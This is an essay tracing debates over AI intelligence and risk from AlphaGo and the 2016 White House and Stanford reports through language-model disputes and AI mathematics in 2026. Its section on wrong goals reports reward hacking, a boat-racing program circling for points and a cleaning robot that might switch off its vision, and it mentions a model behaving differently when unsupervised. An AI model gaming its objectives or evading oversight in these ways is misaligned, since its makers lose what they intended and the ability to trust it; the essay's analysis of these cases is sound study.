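After Deep Blue's first match in 1996, the forecaster Paul Saffo suggested Go as the next measure of machine intelligence. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and the game has far too many possible positions for the exhaustive search that won at chess. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Later that year, a White House committee and a panel convened at Stanford University each published a report on AI, and neither saw much reason to worry at present about machines more intelligent than people.

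### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player*, the policy network had learned from master games to suggest moves a strong player might make, while the value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explained that the policy network only guides the search, which can go further and override its suggestions.

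According to Robohub, the policy network reduces the number of moves to examine at each step, and the value network lets the program evaluate positions without playing every line to the end. If every position offered 200 legal moves, a program looking four moves ahead would have to examine 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, lines of play. If a policy network picked out five promising moves each time, only 5⁴, or 625, lines would remain, and the value network could score the positions they led to. AlphaGo did not keep a fixed number of moves, but it saved work in the same way.

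DeepMind also had the program play millions of games against altered versions of itself. This made AlphaGo closer to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 than to Deep Blue, whose designers had set most of its scoring weights by hand. AlphaGo's makers could not always tell whether it was playing well. Early in the last game, it made a move that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called a "big mistake" in a tweet (reproduced in Fortune, 2016). In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that the move had looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won the game when Lee resigned after 280 moves.

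### From intuition to puzzle

At the time of the match, Go was still seen as a test of real intelligence, as chess once had been. Fortune contrasted it with games that computers had won by calculation, and reported that Go masters thought it required creativity and intuition. DeepMind had a commercial interest in this view and encouraged it. The company had promoted AlphaGo as capable of "intuitive" thought with wide practical uses, according to *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016).

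Krašovec collects four later descriptions that gave the program much less credit. In 2018 Meredith Broussard wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because it had no consciousness. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri pointed out in 2019 that Go has fixed rules and a closed environment, and that life is more complicated. Kate Crawford wrote in 2021 that the program's surprising moves came from statistical analysis of more games than any person could play. In 2023 James Bridle placed Go and chess in a narrow class of puzzles and contrasted them with imagination and creativity.

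Krašovec's explanation, that people tie intelligence to self-awareness, fits Broussard well, but the other three critics gave different reasons. Krašovec answers Crawford by comparing her argument to saying that Lee's brain was merely firing neurons. This comparison, much like Drew McDermott's defence of Deep Blue, is a good reply to anyone who thinks statistics can never amount to intelligence, but it doesn't show that Crawford was thinking about self-awareness. She was disputing the claim that AlphaGo had an "otherworldly intelligence", which was worth disputing whatever one thinks about consciousness.

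The charge of moving the goalposts also requires evidence that the same people changed their standard. Krašovec takes the earlier view of Go mainly from a 2014 *Wired* article and a book by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, and the later view from other people. Bridle and Crawford may never have thought that Go required intuition. By contrast, Douglas Hofstadter's earlier and later opinions about chess are both on record. Gray and Suri also made a fair correction when they pointed out that AlphaGo could not act where nobody had fixed the rules. AI researchers did not generally disown AlphaGo's result, either. In 2021 the panel for AI100, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, still counted it as a grand challenge achieved.

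The official reports of 2016 relied on the older distinction between narrow and general AI. None of Krašovec's four examples could have influenced them, because the earliest dates from 2018.

### The White House report

The White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), appeared on 12 October, seven months after the match. It concluded that what it called "long-term concerns" about superintelligent machines should hardly affect government policy for the time being.

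The committee gave two separate reasons, the first of which was that general AI was a long way off. It saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little progress. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would take at least decades, although a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The covering letter called it very unlikely that AI would reach human-level breadth within 20 years.

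The committee's other reason would hold even if general AI were close. It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. On that reasoning, officials did not need to settle the question before acting. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

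This argument is sensible but incomplete. Work on present systems prepares for later ones when both have the same fault, such as finding loopholes in their instructions. It helps less with faults that appear only in more capable machines. No program in 2016 could have understood that people were supervising it and behaved differently when they weren't, so nobody could have learned to prevent this by fixing those programs. The committee's proposal for longer-term research partly filled this gap. The committee also wanted the government to monitor progress abroad for early warning of important changes.

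Not everyone who worried about superintelligence saw the report as a dismissal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned about superintelligence for years, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate and recommended the research. Hibbard was less pleased. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing, and suspected that officials knew this was an understatement and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

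### The Stanford panel

A month earlier, a panel of 17 experts from universities, companies and research institutes had published AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first in a planned series of reports from Stanford. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Existing systems were specialised, and each new application took years of research. The panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. That is a much bolder claim, and slow progress so far is weak evidence for it.

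The panel's argument about goals and intent resembles Samuel's 1960 reply to Norbert Wiener. Both leave out machines that pursue a badly described goal.

The panel had an interest in calming the public. It predicted pressure for tougher regulation, warned that misunderstandings about what AI is could lead people to oppose useful technology, and called inappropriate regulation a "tragic mistake". In Gieryn's terms, this was a defence of autonomy. When defining the field, the panel placed calculators and human brains on one spectrum of intelligence and complained that AI loses credit for each ability once people get used to it, but when addressing public fears, it stressed how specialised the machines were. These descriptions are compatible, and the machines of 2016 were indeed specialised.

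The panel recommended that governments acquire technical expertise at every level, and that public and private funders spend more on research into fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society. Its remit was life in a typical North American city, so it left out military uses. But according to ActuIA, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped to write the 2021 report, said that the first report "only briefly addressed risks and challenges" and that the second showed much greater concern.

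### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for postponing discussion of AI risk. The day after AlphaGo's first win, he told a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng had no objection to committees on the question but didn't want to sit on one.

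Ng had explained the comparison more fully in an earlier interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that overpopulation might one day kill many people on Mars if humans colonise it, but that nobody can work on the problem productively now. He readily called existing programs intelligent, but he did not see a path from them to sentience, or to software that would "turn evil". In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he attributed the image of killer robots to general intelligence, which he thought might be hundreds or thousands of years away, whereas almost all recent projects were specialised.

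Besides a long timescale, Ng's comparison assumes that danger from AI would build up slowly and in plain view, as overpopulation on Mars would, but people might not get that much warning or time to respond. Ng also assumed that the danger was a machine turning evil. A machine with badly chosen goals could be dangerous without being evil or sentient, and researchers could already study such machines in 2016.

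Baidu made a great deal of money from AI, so Ng had a commercial reason to play down its dangers. But he did not play down all of them. He predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. He would probably not have volunteered this if he had only wanted to protect Baidu's reputation.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the Stanford panel, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The AAAI gave them the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the cleverest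 people at almost everything, and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of the fellows put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as evidence that experts did not consider it a threat to humanity. One fellow, quoted in BioEdge (2025), made the same distinction as the White House committee, saying that people could write single-purpose programs that matched or beat humans, but that the world doesn't divide neatly into single problems. Etzioni also had better evidence than opinion that machines were still far from general intelligence.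 He had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and Inverse reports that none of the 8,000 teams scored above 60 per cent, even on the multiple-choice questions.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are decades away.

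Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so this is weak evidence too. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes a larger survey that Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran that year with Dafoe and other collaborators. Of the machine learning researchers who answered, 48 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12 per cent wanted less.

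Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll's dates for superintelligence did not measure its danger. The dates did matter for urgency, and officials deciding what to do in 2016 could reasonably have given them some weight. But the poll was less reassuring than it looked, even about urgency, because six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years, and governments prepare for many disasters less likely than that.

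Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said the White House report had eased his concern about misleading press coverage. He still disagreed on many details, but said "time will tell".

Dafoe and Russell argued that the danger comes from a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and they credited Wiener with stating the problem in 1960. But Wiener's version did not require the machine to be more intelligent than people. By arguing about superintelligence, both sides left out the narrow systems where researchers could already observe the same problem.

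### Wrong goals in ordinary programs

Four months before the White House report, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley argued for studying that fault directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. The researchers partly agreed with critics who had called talk of superintelligence speculative and imprecise, and wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".

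"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could never list everything the robot should leave alone.

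A general penalty for disturbing things is hard to write. Amodei and colleagues first consider penalising the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the surroundings (sᵢ) and their original state (s₀). A robot with that penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes made by other people. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem but raises another, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. These problems can arise even if the robot is not conscious and is good only at cleaning.

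In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a real case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. A program had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race but trained it on the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

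Clark and Amodei called this behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, and it is not evidence that catastrophe was near. But it shows the mechanism Wiener described in his war game, where a machine wins on points but fails to do what its makers wanted. The example appeared ten weeks after the White House report, so the officials could not have used it, but *Concrete Problems* was available to them.

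The White House committee took the safety of narrow AI systems seriously. It wrote that engineers must avoid unintended behaviour, and that a major challenge was to build systems that could move safely from the laboratory into an unpredictable world. The distinction between narrow and general AI still separated accidents in narrow systems from the "long-term concerns", although the same kind of error could cause both.

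### What governments could have done sooner

Bostrom published his warning about superintelligence in 2014. A reasonable date for its recognition is May 2023, when many leading AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The delay was therefore at most about nine years, or six and a half counting from the White House report. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes the statement and notes that experts still disagree enormously, with estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from effectively zero to 99 per cent.

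The White House report gives the distance between narrow and general AI as a reason for setting a danger aside. No official document does so in the cases of Wiener and Gubrud. But the distinction was probably not decisive. The committee also argued that present and future risks called for the same policies, and it had good evidence that general AI did not yet exist. Etzioni's science test alone would have justified considerable doubt.

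It is also hard to name a law that governments should have passed in 2016. Nobody was selling a general-purpose model, so rules for such models would have been guesswork. Governments more plausibly missed a chance to fund research. Amodei and colleagues had described their five problems as ready for immediate experiments, and governments could have paid for many more such experiments without deciding when general AI would arrive. Showing that the definition was the reason they did not would require something like a budget paper in which an official refused a project like this because general AI was too remote.

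Officials could also have set out in advance what they would do as systems became broader. The committee recommended watching for milestones, but it left a wide gap between its two categories, with no name for a machine that could do thousands of tasks and still fall short of a person. Chatbots of that kind reached the public about six years later, well within the 20 years over which the covering letter called human-level breadth very unlikely. People still dispute whether these chatbots amount to general AI, but the chatbots raised many of the policy questions anyway.

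The committee's own evidence was a reason to allow for faster progress. In a footnote, the committee warned against optimism about AI by citing Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, when it took 40. But it also noted that the best programs' error rate on a popular image recognition test had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, a pace that surprised experts. According to Krašovec, computer scientists had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was at least a decade away.

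## The dispute over whether language models understand

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, soon fell between the narrow and general AI that the White House committee had described in 2016. Their makers first trained them on a task that sounds narrow, guessing the next word of a text. People have argued for years over whether these programs understand what they write. Some who said they don't concluded that they were harmless, while others thought the lack of understanding made them dangerous.

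### How guessing the next word led to other abilities

For any passage of text, a language model gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. During training, a computer looks up the word that actually followed and works out a penalty:

penalty = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the right word, and the logarithm is the natural one. If p was 0.9 the penalty is about 0.1, and if p was 0.01 it is 4.6. The computer then adjusts the model's internal weights, often billions of them, to bring down the average penalty over an enormous collection of text. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. (Real systems use fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

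This procedure can reward arithmetic without specifying it. Suppose a passage runs "Anna had twelve eggs and dropped five, so she had". A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together will spread probability over many numbers. A model that can subtract will put most of the probability on "seven" and receive a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours any internal process that improves prediction, including processes the developers didn't specify.

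OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was an early sign of this. OpenAI found that the model would attempt a summary if "TL;DR:" was typed after an article, because people on the web often write that before summarising something. The summaries were poor, but nobody had trained the model to write them. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger. After seeing a few worked examples, the full model, with 175 billion weights, answered every two-digit addition correctly, while a version with 13 billion weights got about half right.

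That result contradicted a forecast made the same year by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) showed that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. They were wrong about the sum, but not necessarily about their main claim. They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker wants to convey, and a correct answer doesn't show that a program has anything to convey.

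Next-word prediction also upset the old division between narrow and general AI, because training on a narrow task produced broad abilities. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to everything else. Human abilities don't all depend on language in this way, since someone who loses it to brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Companies now also train their models on people's ratings of their answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, so "next-word predictor" still describes how the models produce text but leaves out much of how they learned to do it.

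### GPT-2 and the parrots

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete one in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had dismissed the caution as publicity. The alarm does look premature for GPT-2 itself, but it didn't depend on any claim that the model understood English, because a program can mass-produce convincing falsehoods without understanding them.

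Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues developed the same point much more fully in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches words together according to probabilities learned from its training text, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that readers supply the meaning themselves, as ELIZA's users did.

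"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was mostly about the harms of large language models. Training them used a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit. The text scraped from the web for training overrepresented some groups and contained abuse of others, and there was too much of it for anyone to check. Extremists could use the models to fill message boards with posts from fake recruits. The paper also described the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, which hid the error from the officers who relied on it. In cases like this, the harm comes from a lack of understanding, so denying that models understand is a reason for more caution.

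Google, where Gebru worked, asked that the paper be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, objected that the paper ignored work on reducing energy use and bias. Nobody at Google seems to have responded that the models understood language, or that their lack of understanding made them safe.

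Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the phrase in a 2022 tweet that Bender quotes: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined Altman's claim to be creating artificial intelligence. The tweet also shifted a definition by giving a lower account of people, without changing the account of machines.

A better objection came from *Emergent World Representations*, first posted in 2022, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could tell from the model's internal activity which squares held which colour of disc, and when they changed that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So a system trained only on sequences can form something like a picture of what the sequences describe. But Othello has only 64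 squares and fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the ordinary world a chatbot represents.

Even perfect knowledge of how a model works might not end the argument, because a chatbot may meet one standard of understanding and fail another. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) separates several meanings of "understanding". Some philosophers look for competent behaviour, others for the right kind of internal process, and others for a connection to the world through perception and action.

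Bender has kept the same standard for understanding, so nobody can fairly accuse her of moving the goalposts. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (August 2026) still called the models "synthetic text extruding machines" and still wrote mainly about harm. But her standard is of little use for judging how capable the models have become, and the dangers of 2021 were largely those of programs that write fluently but reason badly.

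### Announcements in 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on their tests of GPT-4. They gave the model tasks they thought unlikely to be in its training text. GPT-4 drew a recognisable unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams, and it explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in Nguyen).

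Outsiders had trouble checking this because the team had used a version of the model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data either, so no one could rule out that it contained similar puzzles. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Still, anyone with access to the released model could soon confirm the breadth of its abilities.

That October, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in an essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose. As Musser explains, they relied on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Older advocates of AGI were unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser in 2026 that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first,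 and Ben Goertzel said that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, only did things he could do himself, but faster. All three could be right, because Bach is judging the models by their efficiency, Goertzel by their originality, and Agüera y Arcas by their breadth.

Agüera y Arcas declared that AGI had arrived, but he was not an alarmist. Three months earlier, he and three co-authors had published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, which argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm already taking place. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also believed that the models understood language, but he left Google in May 2023 to warn about their dangers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long denied that the models understood anything, signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones.

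### Critics who inferred safety

Some people did argue that AI's limits made it safe. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". Arthur Samuel had made the same argument in reply to Norbert Wiener 63 years earlier. Neither argument rules out harm from a machine that isn't alive, such as the bottle factory in Wiener's example.

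Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had a more careful argument. A safety researcher had resigned from OpenAI, warning that people urgently needed ways to control much smarter systems. LeCun replied in May 2024 that they first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that fear of powerful AI was "complete B.S." Nguyen summarises his reasons: present systems cannot plan or reason well and do not understand the world. LeCun expected capable machines to need a different design, and thought engineers could make that design safe when they had one.

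Like Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, this view depends on a prediction that danger is distant and that there will be warning before it arrives. Commercial interest only partly explains the view. Meta benefited from light regulation, but LeCun kept saying in public that language models were a dead end while the company was spending heavily on them.

These statements give a lack of life or understanding as the reason to dismiss a danger, which is the kind of evidence that was missing in the cases of chess and companion chatbots. It is unclear whether they delayed any action. Many leading scientists signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, while the argument about understanding was at its height. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of large models that both LeCun and Andreessen's firm had opposed. In explaining the veto, he objected that the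 bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not cite a lack of intelligence in the models.

The influence may have been stronger outside government. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left persuaded itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. It quotes the magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. People who assume a technology will never work may prepare for the wrong dangers, even if they hate it too much to be complacent about it.

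### A Turing test that "barely made the news"

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in close to its original form. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. The 284 participants were students and people paid to take part online. The researchers instructed some of the programs to play a shy young person who knew internet slang.

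| Program | Judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would pick it as the human 50 per cent of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than that, and so more often than they picked the real people. In 1950 Alan Turing had predicted only that, by about 2000, judges would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. ELIZA, a program nearly sixty years old, scored higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 itself scored only 36 per cent when it was not given a character to play, so the test measured acting as much as ability.

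Jones and Bergen treated the result as evidence of humanlikeness but left open whether it showed intelligence. They were more definite that programs could now stand in for people in short conversations without anyone noticing, which would benefit scammers, among others. Scientific American wrote later that year that the achievement "barely made the news" and took this as a sign that standards were shifting.

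Some critics can't be accused of changing their standard after the fact, because they had rejected conversation as a test of understanding long before a machine passed it convincingly. Joseph Weizenbaum did so in 1966 and John Searle in 1980. In 2014, after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had fooled a third of its judges, Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that researchers should instead ask a program to watch a video and answer questions about it. It is harder to show that the general public didn't change its standard, because few people said in advance what they would conclude if a machine passed.

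### Apple's puzzles

By 2025 the leading companies were selling reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. That June, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step, because standard mathematics questions might have been in the training data.

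One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, while reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model solved none. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less of their reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving the reasoning models the correct procedure did not help.

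Marcus called the paper a possible "knockout blow" for language models, because a short conventional program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He also argued that models ran out of space for long lists of moves, and reported that they did well when asked for a program that would print the list. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors.

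Lack of space explains failure on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't easily explain failure at around eight discs. Apple allowed about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. If one move takes ten tokens, that is room for 6,400 moves. Eight discs need only 255 moves, while 12 need 4,095 and 13 need 8,191. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues that July, reached much the same conclusion. Models still had trouble at about eight discs, but once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs of travellers.

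Apple had found a real weakness in how models carry out long procedures, but had overstated it. People also make mistakes when they write out hundreds of moves by hand, and few would conclude that they can't think. Marcus could fairly answer that people expect a computer to do better. Neither side's interpretation helps much in judging how dangerous a model is, since a model that writes a program to solve the puzzle gets the same result as one that lists the moves.

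### Mathematics in 2026

Progress in mathematics challenged the sceptics far more. People had mocked the models a few years earlier because they could not reliably multiply (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026), but in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems had known answers, but mathematicians who had thought the models too error-prone to be useful began to try them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

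Judgments of AI's mathematical ability then went out of date quickly. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and Scientific American reported that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". By the spring, AI appeared to have at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In a second round that June, 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to mark the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of ten problems earned a pass across four AI systems.

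In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and on 6 October it released 372 more results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. He posted a four-page note. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that the proof itself ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

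Bender argues in a 2026 encyclopedia entry that claims about what models can do are extrapolations from a limited set of test questions. This is a sensible doubt about exam scores, but it doesn't apply to a checked proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it.

One response was that AI was chiefly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. A machine might find those by searching very widely, as Deep Blue did with chess moves. In August this fitted the evidence fairly well. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved so far were settled by counterexamples, although AI could also prove difficult theorems. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, sorted the results into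 counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

Gowers also showed that the word "counterexample" is imprecise. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some size N is a sum of three primes. This celebrated theorem could be classed as a counterexample, because N refutes the statement "however far you go, there are larger odd numbers that are not such sums". Any count of counterexamples therefore depends on how the person counting uses the word.

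Even so, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21 per cent. This shows that AI was no longer succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples, though it doesn't settle whether AI finds them more easily than proofs. Gowers had said in his first paragraph that his remarks would probably be of lasting value only as a record of how things stood in early August.

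The essay on Schneier's site also claimed that no AI had yet developed a substantial new theory, which is harder to test. The mathematician Roman Sauer, giving his first reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had taken the trick from one branch of mathematics and liked to use it in unexpected places. This supports the view that AI recombines human ideas. But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and he began by repeating the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. The essay predicted that its distinction would fail "sooner rather than later".

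Other objections did not concern intelligence. Some people complained that the results had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, agreed that he knew of no direct applications, but answered that anyone who harped on this did not understand how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science advance. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In Gieryn's terms, the group was defending a profession's autonomy, while conceding that the machine did the work.

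### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The sceptics' most serious remaining distinction is between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Two of the three had drawn much the same distinction nearly two years earlier, although it could look like one more retreat by the sceptics after the Riemann proof, which came ten days after the paper.

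In December 2024 Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, considered what would happen if models spent more computation on each answer. They expected gains in coding and mathematics, where a correct solution is easier to check than to find, but thought them unlikely in writing or translation. They also explained how much the gains depend on the checker's accuracy. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a perfect checker will pick out the one correct answer, but a checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred will also pass about ten bad ones. The proof checker Lean is very close to perfect, which helps to explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics.

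The sceptics named the right subjects in advance but underestimated how large the gains in them would be. They called the evidence for large gains unconvincing and wondered whether any real problem would benefit from a model writing millions of tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's October results took between one and twenty million tokens.

Their 2024 essay gave no clear test of open-ended work, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to an agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agent had six days, computing time for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out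 of 6.

The agents completed all the engineering. They proposed directions similar to the human researchers', then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial data. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

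Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, acknowledges that the team is known for a particular position on self-improving AI and that this could influence the work. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. OpenAI released Astra in September, a month after the study appeared.

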